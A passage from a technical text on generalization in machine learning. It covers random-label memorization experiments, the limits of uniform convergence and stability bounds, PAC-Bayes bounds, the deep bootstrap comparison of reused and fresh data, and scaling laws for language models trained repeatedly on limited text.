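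Stock returns also change over time, so the experiment cannot separate sampling error from a real shift. KL DRO, which guards only against sampling error, had the lowest average return and the worst tail losses. This could be because the market changed between the training and test periods, or because the theory behind the KL set assumes independent returns, and 90 overlapping 30-day returns contain much less information than 90 independent ones.

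## Neural networks that can memorize random labels

The newspaper seller fits one number to 50 days of demand, while a small image network fits more than a million numbers to 50,000 pictures. That may be enough numbers to store every training label. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether standard networks can do this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same optimizer and settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so training accuracy well above the 10% expected by chance means the network has memorized labels.

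The table shows the runs without weight decay or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
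| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The Inception network has a generalization gap of 14 points on the true labels and 90 points on the random ones, although only the labels changed. The number of parameters also does not explain the differences between networks, since the network with one hidden layer has the fewest parameters and the largest gap on the true labels, at 49 points.

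Zhang and colleagues also replaced only some of the labels with random ones. As the share of random labels grew, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks were therefore learning from the remaining true labels while memorizing the false ones. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, an Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. Regularization made less difference than people had expected from theory. With data augmentation and weight decay, the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05%, only about three points higher than without them.

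### Why bounds on the whole class become vacuous

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can follow coin-flip labels, so the experiment comes close to measuring it directly. Suppose we merge the ten classes into two and the networks can still match any labeling of the sample. Then 2ℜₙ equals 1, and the bound from the coin-flipping example becomes

R(f) ≤ 0 + 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

which is vacuous. The labels enter this bound only through the training error, which is zero for both the true and the random labels. The bound must therefore give the same limit in both cases, and that limit has to be high enough for the random ones.

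The VC dimension has the same problem. A class that can match every labeling of 50,000 images shatters them, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000. With that many examples, the VC bound on Rademacher complexity becomes vacuous at a dimension of about 2,300.

An experiment can try only a few labelings, but Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labeling of n distinct inputs with d features. The hidden layer consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, and places one unit's threshold just below each input. The lowest input then activates one unit, and each later input activates one more. One can therefore set the output weights in order, choosing each to give the next input its required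 value without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10 this takes just over 100,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the tested networks have.

Better constants would not make uniform convergence bounds informative for a class of networks that can memorize random labels. Some network in the class classifies 25,000 of the 50,000 images correctly and the other 25,000 incorrectly, so its error rate is 0% on one half and 100% on the other. Both halves are samples from P, and the network's population risk must differ from at least one of these error rates by 50 percentage points or more. A uniform margin for 25,000 examples therefore cannot be below 50 points.

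### Only the networks that training produces

Training on true labels may reach only a small, well-behaved part of the class. Several groups therefore derived bounds from the size of the trained weights instead of their number. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values as the sample grew. At these rates, using 16 times as many examples would cut the test error by about 70% and raise the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

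They then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails even over only the classifiers that training produces. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has a short informative part, equal to 2y times a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and a long noisy part with D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After training, the weights on the informative part equal 2nu, and the weights on the noisy part equal the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by that example's label.

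With n = 100 and D = 100,000, we can calculate the classifier's output times the true label, which is positive for a right answer:

| Input | Informative part | Noisy part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies about 4 new examples in 100,000. But it misclassifies every training example when the noise in it is negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the negated sample is exactly as probable as the original.

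Uniform convergence lets us exclude a fraction δ of the possible samples and drop every classifier trained on an excluded sample, but the uniform margin is still close to 1. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, neither the sample nor its negated version is excluded. Training on any of these samples produces a classifier with a population risk near zero and an error of 100% on the negated sample. No tighter margin is possible for this algorithm, because the class now contains only classifiers that training returns, nearly all of which have a population risk near zero.

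Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they made a new dataset by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label, the network misclassified every point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with tiny distortions around the training points.

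Nagarajan and Kolter restrict their claim to two-sided bounds, though they show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their examples. The uniform margin is large only because the classifiers' error on some samples is far above their population risk. If every classifier in the class has a population risk below 0.1%, none can have a sample error more than 0.1 percentage points below its population risk, so a one-sided margin would be tiny. To prove that directly, however, we would need to know already that the risks are small, and the standard proofs bound both directions at once. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

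### A surrogate for the trained predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a different predictor that behaves similarly. For any surrogate g, the expected generalization gap splits into three parts:

E[R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] = E[R(f̂) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − R̂(g)] + E[R̂(g) − R̂(f̂)].

Only the middle part requires uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. A good surrogate fits the training data less closely than f̂ but has nearly the same population risk.

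In linear regression, Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. For the interpolator with five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, the gap of 1.07σ² is the sum of 0.057σ² from fitting the noise, 0.013σ² from the surrogate's own gap, and σ² from the surrogate's training error. They prove that no class containing the interpolator with high probability can have a small uniform margin, but that the margin for the surrogates goes to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting.

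A second example is modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of 40 bits, and the classifier is right everywhere except on exact opposites of training inputs (unless the opposite is itself in the training set). With 1,000 training examples, its population risk is below one in a billion. Yet flipping every bit in the sample gives an equally probable sample on which the classifier is almost always wrong. To build the surrogate, we redraw some bits of each training input at random. This removes most of the errors on the flipped sample and leaves the expected population risk unchanged. If we redraw 20 of the 40 bits, their formula limits the expected generalization gap to 0.7%.

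So uniform convergence can still be useful even when it fails for the trained predictor itself. But the proofs in both examples rely on knowledge that a practitioner lacks, such as the noise-free labels or the exact form of the classifier's mistakes. The reply shows what an explanation for real networks could look like, but it does not provide one.

### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained predictor depends on any single example, without reference to the hypothesis class. Let A(S) be the predictor that algorithm A returns for the sample S, and let ℓ(f, z) be the loss of f on the example z = (x, y). Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with its ith example zᵢ replaced by a fresh draw z′ from P. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if no such replacement, in any sample, changes the loss on any example by more than β.

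The expected generalization gap is then at most β:

1. Since z′ is independent of S, the expected population risk equals E[ℓ(A(S), z′)].
2. Both zᵢ and z′ come independently from P, so exchanging them changes no probabilities. Hence E[ℓ(A(S), z′)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)].
3. The expected empirical risk is the average of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] over i. Subtracting it gives

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] ≤ β.

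The expected gap therefore equals the average increase in the loss on an example when we replace that example in the training set with another. For the memorizer with coin-flip labels, the loss rises from zero to one half, which accounts for its gap of 50 points.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks a random example and moves the weights a small step to reduce the loss on it. Consider two runs that make the same random choices on samples differing in one example. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, and changes by at most M when the weights move by one unit. Most steps use an example that both samples share, and if the step is small enough, it cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, a step of size α uses the differing example and adds at most 2αM to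 the distance. Adding up the steps and multiplying by M gives, on average over the random choices, the bound that *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) reproduces:

β ≤ (2M²/n) Σₜ αₜ.

With 10,000 examples, steps of 0.01 and M = 1, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 1 after fifty passes, so shorter training gives a better bound.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the weights in two training runs can move further apart even on examples the runs share. Hardt and colleagues also have a bound for this case, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it allows very few passes over the data, while networks are usually trained for many.

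Uniform stability also has to hold for every sample, including samples with random labels, and a sharper analysis of SGD would not remove this difficulty. The small Inception network had a gap of 90 points on random labels, so its training procedure has a β of at least about 0.9 for the error loss. The same β applies to the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Defining stability as an average over samples from P makes it depend on the labels. But the weakest such definition is equivalent to bounding the expected gap itself, and researchers have found it hard to calculate without solving the original problem first.

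### A prior over networks

The Occam bound does better on this point because it gives each predictor its own margin, according to a weight fixed before anyone sees the data. PAC-Bayes theory extends it to distributions over predictors. One chooses a prior π before seeing the data, and any distribution ρ, called the posterior, afterwards. For losses between 0 and 1, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the standard theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

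E_ρ[R(f)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂(f)] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the newsvendor problem, here between two distributions over predictors. The guarantee is for a stochastic predictor, which draws a new f from ρ for each input.

If ρ puts all its probability on one f, the divergence is ln(1/π(f)), and the result is almost the same as the Occam bound. Spreading ρ over many good predictors lowers the divergence. Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training sets the weight to 1. A normal posterior centered there adds 4.6 to the divergence if its standard deviation is 0.01, and 0.8 if it is 0.5. A network gets a small margin if random changes to its weights hardly affect its errors.

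Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, made this work for networks with far more parameters than examples. One of their networks had 600 hidden units and about 470,000 weights. They trained it on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the weights that SGD had found, they adjusted a normal distribution over the weights to make the PAC-Bayes bound as low as possible. The resulting stochastic network had a test error of 3.4%, and the bound was 16.1%. Its divergence from the prior was about 5,100, or roughly 0.01 per weight. (The square-root formula above would give about 24.5%, but they used a tighter version.)

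The bound is nearly five times the measured error, and it does not cover the original SGD network, which had a test error of 1.8%. But it distinguishes true labels from random ones. A stochastic network that fitted random labels perfectly in this two-class task would still have a population risk of 50%, so the theorem implies a divergence of at least about n/2, or 27,500. Memorizing random labels therefore requires the posterior to move much further from the prior than fitting the true labels did, and Dziugaite and Roy's bound on random labels was vacuous.

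### Whether deep learning needs a new theory

Five years after Dziugaite and Roy's result, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation for the random-label experiment. Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that the explanation had existed for decades. In his view, a learner can use a very flexible class of functions, provided it has a soft preference for simple solutions among those that fit the data. His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. It fits structured data with a smooth curve but can still fit pure noise exactly.

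Wilson supports this with several results. When some CIFAR-10 labels are random, a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, also fits all the labels, and its test error rises with the share of random labels. The explanation also does not seem to depend on SGD. Other researchers found that gradient descent on the whole training set works nearly as well as SGD, and that even drawing weights at random until the training loss is low can give competitive test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any good measure of generalization should give different values for true and random labels. PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds meet this criterion, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not.

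To show that the bounds can be tight, Wilson cites the 16.6% limit that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because they fitted the prior to part of the training data. The bound then had to account only for what the network learned from the rest, which makes it more like a test on held-out examples. With a prior fixed in advance, their limit was 58.2%, which is well below the 90% error of random guessing but still far from the true error.

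Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that Wilson's explanation is persuasive because of the word "simplicity". Classical theorems link the richness of a class of predictors to the generalization gap under any distribution. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual predictors, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking that to the gap. They accept that compression bounds apply to individual predictors and can be informative, but these bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

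The Occam bound is a theorem about individual predictors, and it cannot explain why networks with short descriptions should fit photographs so well. Wilson answers that neural networks and real-world data both tend toward low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that short computer programs can produce them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this assumption still needs explaining. Wilson acknowledges that researchers are only beginning to understand why larger networks tend more strongly toward compressible solutions.

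As in linear regression, the generalization gap of an interpolating predictor cannot fall below the noise level. A bound on the gap can still be very informative, such as a proof that the population risk is at most 6% when the noise is 5%. Another of their arguments, that the noise level makes any such bound vacuous, therefore goes too far.

Explaining one experiment is also a lower standard than many theorists set. Nagarajan and Kolter listed what a satisfactory bound should do:

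- be small
- improve with the width or depth of the network whenever the real error does
- apply to the network as trained, without modification
- rise with the share of random labels
- fall with more data at the same rate as the real error.

No bound they knew of in 2019 met even the first four together. According to Bazinet and colleagues, most bounds for medium-sized and large networks are still vacuous or apply only to a modified network. Researchers also disagree about which bounds are informative. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives guarantees that depend on dividing up the input space. Bazinet and colleagues describe these guarantees as vacuous, despite the paper's title.

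Their own method returns to the idea of a surrogate, in a form that one can calculate. They train a simpler model h that has a good PAC-Bayes or compression bound, and then count how often it disagrees with the network f on unlabeled examples that neither has seen. Since f can be wrong only where h is wrong or the two disagree, for the error loss

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr(f and h disagree).

If the surrogate's error is at most 10% and the surrogate and the network disagree on 4% of 5,000 new inputs, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.7 points, so the network's error is at most 15.7%. The method places no restrictions on the network or its training. Bazinet and colleagues applied it to image networks and to two language models that classified product reviews, and reported much stronger guarantees than earlier bounds for unmodified networks.

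If the only aim is to certify a finished network, a labeled test set usually gives a smaller margin, so the surrogate method is mainly useful when labels are expensive. Neither method explains why the Inception network had a much smaller gap than the one with a single hidden layer, and neither could have predicted it before training. Wilson is right that the random-label experiment is consistent with existing theory, but that theory does not yet predict which networks will generalize well.

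## The same image classifier trained on reused and on fresh data

When a network fits its training set exactly, its generalization gap equals its test error, so splitting the test error into training error and gap explains nothing. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, made a different comparison. They trained the same network twice for the same number of steps, once on a finite sample that it went through many times and once on images that were new at every step. Let f_t be the network after t steps on reused data, and g_t its twin after t steps on fresh data. Then

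R(f_t) = R(g_t) + [R(f_t) − R(g_t)].

The quantity in brackets is the bootstrap error, named after the bootstrap in statistics, which draws repeatedly from a sample as a substitute for drawing from the population. It directly measures how much error replacing P by P̂ adds, because the two runs differ in nothing else. Both of its terms are errors on new images, so training error is not included.

### Why one pass optimizes the population risk

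At step t, SGD moves the weights wₜ against the gradient ∇ℓ(wₜ, zₜ) of the loss on one example, zₜ. During a single pass, wₜ depends only on earlier examples, so zₜ is an independent draw from P and

E[∇ℓ(wₜ, zₜ) | wₜ] = ∇R(wₜ).

The average step therefore follows the slope of the population risk, even though nobody can compute that risk. This stops being true in the second pass, because wₜ already depends on zₜ. The steps now follow the slope of the empirical risk, which reflects chance features of the sample.

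For the same reason, the loss on each new example just before its step is an unbiased estimate of the current population risk, so it shows no gap. Finite data still leave some excess risk, because the examples run out. Suppose a learner predicts numbers with mean μ and variance σ², and after the tth number moves its prediction 1/t of the way towards it, so that its prediction is always the average of the numbers so far. After n numbers its population risk is σ²(1 + 1/n), and the excess of σ²/n remains because there are no more examples to reduce it. ERM on the same numbers gives the same average and excess risk, but its training error is σ²(1 − 1/n), as in least squares with one parameter.

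*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds this difference in the equations for networks without nonlinear units. When every step uses the same full sample, a term linking each step to earlier ones builds up the difference between test and training loss. When every step uses a fresh batch, that term is absent, and sampling only adds noise that is uncorrelated from step to step.

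### Fifty thousand images a hundred times, or five million once

CIFAR-10 has too few images for a long run on fresh data, so Nakkiran and colleagues built a larger dataset of similar images, CIFAR-5m. They generated 6 million images with a diffusion model (a network that produces images by gradually removing noise) and labeled them with a classifier that has 98.5% accuracy. One run made 100 passes (epochs) through 50,000 of these images, and the other made one pass through 5 million. With batches of 128 images, each run takes about 39,000 steps, compared with 391 for a single pass over the 50,000 images.

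The comparison included a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer. For each, the test error after training on reused data stayed close to the test error after training on fresh data, even where the generalization gap was large. The comparison also included 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, and their final test errors under the two kinds of training were often within 3 percentage points of each other.

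A test of the result on real photographs used ImageNet pictures that the classifier had to label as hunting dogs or birds. One model trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs, and the other trained on all 155,000 available images for just under eight. Random cropping and flipping made each repeat look different, but the larger set still provided only roughly fresh data, so the comparison may understate the bootstrap error.

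The experiments bear on why some networks generalize better than others, a question that the bounds for neural networks left open. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters to a fully connected version with 1.17 billion, which can represent every function that the smaller one can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network had a much lower test error. It also learned much faster from fresh images, where memorizing earlier ones doesn't help. Its advantage is therefore not limited to how it fits a finite sample. The remaining question is why it learns faster, which concerns optimization rather than the generalization gap.

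A network can have a small bootstrap error without having learned anything. On random labels, both runs do no better than chance, so the bootstrap error is near zero however large the generalization gap is. For the same reason, stability bounds, which limit the generalization gap, cannot closely track the bootstrap error.

### The choice of error measure

These results use the soft error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It equals the error rate of a classifier that samples its answer from the network's probabilities.

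Suppose 80% of images of a certain kind are labelled "cat" and 20% "dog". After enough fresh data, a network assigns "cat" a probability of 80% and always answers "cat", so it is wrong 20% of the time. A network that has fitted every label in a finite sample tends to reproduce the mixture, answering "dog" for about a fifth of such images, so it is wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The ordinary error rates would differ by 12 points even with very large samples, while the soft error is 32% for both networks.

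Using soft error also favors the main claim, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that the two runs were often closer in soft error than in ordinary error. The runs moved far apart in the loss that training minimizes, which is −ln of the probability assigned to the correct label. A network trained to convergence on reused data becomes overconfident. If it assigns the correct label 0.1% where the network trained on fresh data assigns 10%, the soft errors are 99.9% and 90%, but the losses are 6.9 and 2.3. The claim that reuse does little harm therefore holds for classification error but not for the quality of the probabilities.

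### A cost in steps

Nakkiran and colleagues stopped both runs when the training error on the reused images fell below 1%. After that point the reused-data run hardly changes, while its twin keeps improving. Write T for the stopping time and g_∞ for the limit of training on fresh data. The full cost of having a finite sample is then

R(f_T) − R(g_∞) = [R(f_T) − R(g_T)] + [R(g_T) − R(g_∞)].

In the experiments, the left bracket, the bootstrap error, was small. The right bracket, the error that remains because useful learning ended after T steps, can still be large. When Nakkiran and colleagues enlarged the training set, both brackets shrank, but the main effect was to increase T. A network trained on too few images therefore performs much like one trained on unlimited images but stopped too early.

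Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods*, proved that this happens in kernel regression, a model that is linear in a fixed set of features and approximates some very wide networks. Their simulations used 8,000 examples with 400 input coordinates. That is enough to learn the linear part of the target, which has 400 coefficients, but not the quadratic part, which has about 80,000. Learning goes through three stages:

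1. Both runs learn the linear part, and training and test errors stay together.
2. The training error on reused data falls to zero, with little effect on predictions for new inputs. The fresh-data run has not yet begun to learn the quadratic part, so the two test errors remain close.
3. The fresh-data run learns the quadratic part and moves ahead.

In this model, the bootstrap error stays small partly because the fresh-data run is on a plateau. The middle stage disappears at some sample sizes, such as those close to the number of coefficients in one of the parts.

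### Altered copies as a substitute for fresh data

If training on reused images falls short mainly because it converges too soon, delaying convergence without degrading the images should help. Data augmentation can do this. For a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, random crops and flips hardly changed learning from fresh images but delayed convergence on reused ones. For a fully connected network, the same crops and flips made learning from fresh images significantly worse.

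Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured an augmentation's exchange rate, the number of additional real images that would improve an unaugmented network as much as the augmentation does. They used CINIC-10, a collection of about 200,000 images similar to CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images, TrivialAug, which applies a randomly chosen transformation along with flips and crops, improved the network as much as about 100,000 more real images would. Its value fell quickly as the number of real images grew, because the altered images do not quite follow P. Horizontal flips helped less at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated beyond the size of the dataset. Replacing each image with a single TrivialAug version made the network worse, but using several versions of each image made it better, so the benefit comes from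 the variety of the copies.

Augmented data can be as good as fresh data if the alteration never changes the answer. Ghosh and colleagues studied targets that stay the same when the d input coordinates shift around a circle. They proved that, in high dimensions, adding all shifted copies of n examples is equivalent to having nd independent examples. In their simulation, 8,000 examples would be equivalent to 3.2 million.

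The result also qualifies the idea that methods generalize well because they learn quickly from fresh data. In the theory, the method with the shifts built in learns from fresh data at the same rate as the ordinary method. It reaches a lower error on a finite sample because it can keep learning for d times as long.

### Where the two runs move apart

Nakkiran and colleagues reported larger bootstrap errors with small samples and without augmentation, and they had no theory of when the error is small. They also gave a simple example where the error is large. The inputs have 1,000 features, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.1, and the label equals one of the ten. A linear model trained on fresh data approaches zero error. A large-sample calculation predicts that one trained on 20 examples ends with a squared error of about 0.7, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

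They then replaced the label with its sign and used 100 examples. With these labels, no linear model can get a loss below 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, so the fresh-data run leveled off. The reused-data run stayed close to it while the generalization gap grew. The bootstrap error can thus be small because the model is too limited to benefit from more data.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, compared reused with fresh data in linear regression with noisy labels. When the number of epochs K is small compared with ln n, training for K epochs on n examples works nearly as well as one pass over Kn fresh ones. For much larger K, the excess risk stays at the level of ordinary least squares, while training on fresh data keeps reducing it. With 50,000 examples and features of equal variance, their formula implies that repetition can do no better than one pass over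 about 2.7 times as many fresh examples. The ln n threshold depends on a constant step size, and the limit is higher when the features have unequal variances.

In the worst case, a second pass can undo the first. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied convex losses that may have kinks. One pass with steps of order 1/√n gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. They constructed problems in which one more pass with the same steps raises the excess risk to a constant, however large n is. From the second pass onward, the worst-case excess after T steps of size η is of order

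1/(ηT) + η√T.

With the best step size, this is T^(−1/4), so returning to the one-pass rate would take about n passes. The constructed problems have far more dimensions than examples, and the question remains open for smooth losses. Vansover-Hager and colleagues also showed that after one pass, SGD can fit its own training sample badly while predicting new examples nearly as well as possible, so a small generalization gap cannot explain why one pass works.

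Neural networks can also get worse with further training. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used an approximation from statistical physics to study how a network with m hidden units trains on noisy labels. The network first learns the relevant features, with a negligible gap between training and test error. It fits the noise only after a time proportional to m, and its test error then rises as it loses the features it had learned. Larger networks therefore overfit later, although the analysis assumes that the amount of data grows with the network.

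Label noise also separated the two runs in *Similarity and Generalization* (Fonseca and Guidetti, 2022). Fonseca and Guidetti trained networks to judge whether two handwritten digits were the same, using either 12,000 pairs for 40 epochs or 480,000 pairs once. When 10% of the pair labels were wrong, the test errors diverged for every architecture and loss they tried, with higher error on the run that reused data. A network can memorize a wrong label that it sees 40 times, whereas seeing it once has little influence. The paper measured ordinary error, so using soft error may remove some of the difference.

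### When reused data work better

The bootstrap error can also be negative. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. After about a billion training examples, models trained on new pairs throughout had learned an average of 27 of the divisors from 1 to 100. Models trained on 25 million pairs, each used about 42 times, had learned 62. With only a million distinct pairs, the models overfitted and stopped at 21. In multiplication modulo 67, none of 30 models trained on new examples learned the task, while 7 of 25 models trained on 50 million examples, each used 12 times, reached 99% accuracy.

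In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) traced a similar effect to random variation in the sample. In one of their tasks, the input is a string of 20 signs and the label is the product of six of them. Gradient descent converged in 1,500 steps on a random sample of 16,384 strings, but took more than 2,000 on all 1,048,576 possible strings. Every step used the whole dataset, so strings in the smaller sample were not repeated more often.

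They attribute this to chance imbalances in a small sample, which make the network's second layer grow faster and so speed up learning in the first. Training first on a small set helped about as much with random labels as with the true labels, so the benefit does not come from information about the task. Adjusting the initial weights or the learning rate of each layer removed much of the difference. Training on fresh data was therefore slower partly because the standard settings suited it less well. Nakkiran and colleagues gave both runs the same settings, so their bootstrap error may likewise combine the harm from a finite sample with an optimization advantage from reusing data.

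## Language models trained repeatedly on a fixed body of text

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. Until a few years ago, developers trained most large models on each text only once, so every step used fresh data. This becomes harder as training runs grow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining, the main training run on general text, grows fourfold each year. Over five years, that would mean about a thousand times as much compute and 16% more text. Developers who run out of text can train on the same text several times, and from the second pass onward the model is fitting P̂ instead of P.

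### The data term of the Chinchilla law

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted a formula for the final loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The Chinchilla law, named after a language model, predicts a loss of E + A/N^α + B/D^β for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the approximation error from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited data. The five constants depend on the text and the training setup. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted them to single-pass runs on filtered web text and found E = 1.84, A = 217, α = 0.30, B = 4,964 and β = 0.427. With these values, the predicted loss for a model with 500 million parameters trained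 on a billion tokens is 1.84 + 0.53 + 0.71 = 3.08. With ten billion tokens, the data term falls from 0.71 to 0.27.

In a single pass, D measures both the amount of distinct text and the amount of training. The data term therefore combines estimation error with optimization error, and single-pass runs cannot separate them. Repeating the text adds training but no distinct text, so the scaling law needs an extension.

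### Counting repeated text at a discount

The best-known extension dates from 2023. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced D with a smaller, effective amount of data. If U unique tokens are repeated R times after the first pass,

D_eff = U + cU(1 − e^(−R/c)),

where c is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs mean R = 3, so

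D_eff = U + 15U(1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 3.72U.

Over four epochs, repeated tokens are worth 91% as much as fresh ones. In measured losses, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

Under this formula, repetition can raise the effective data to at most 16U and never does harm. In practice, repetition sometimes did do harm. In runs of 44 epochs, for example, the loss began to rise midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of the fit and expected that suitable regularization could prevent the rise.

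### Weight decay at thirty times the usual strength

Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit compute. With the usual settings, a model with 300 million parameters improved over the first several epochs and then got worse. Larger models helped little, even when they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. Using ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

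They then also tuned the weight decay, the neural-network counterpart of the ridge penalty. The usual setting is 0.1.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay was 32 times the usual value. With the tuned settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss, much as a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the double-descent peak in linear regression. The losses followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. They extrapolated this estimate from a curve with three constants fitted to four points. The estimate varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds, but comparing seeds does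 not test whether the curve has the right shape.

### Averaging several models

Another way to spend compute is to train K models on the same text with different random seeds and average their logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to add up to 1. If model k gives token y the probability p_k(y), the loss of the ensemble when y comes next is

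−ln p(y) = (1/K) Σₖ [−ln p_k(y)] + ln Z, where Z = Σ_y Πₖ p_k(y)^(1/K).

Z is below 1 unless all the models agree, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, and the difference depends only on how much they disagree. Suppose one model gives two possible words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and another gives them 40% and 60%. Then Z = √0.32 + √0.12 = 0.912, and the ensemble's loss is 0.092 below the members' average whichever word comes next.

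This fits what Kim and colleagues found when they tuned the members. The best large ensembles used more epochs and less weight decay than the best single model. Such members overfit more, and so do worse individually, but they probably also disagree more. The tuning lowered the estimated limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. The main losses for 200 million tokens are:

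| Recipe | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 | Measured |
| One regularized model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Measured |
| Eight averaged models of that size | 3.32 | Measured |
| One regularized model of unlimited size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
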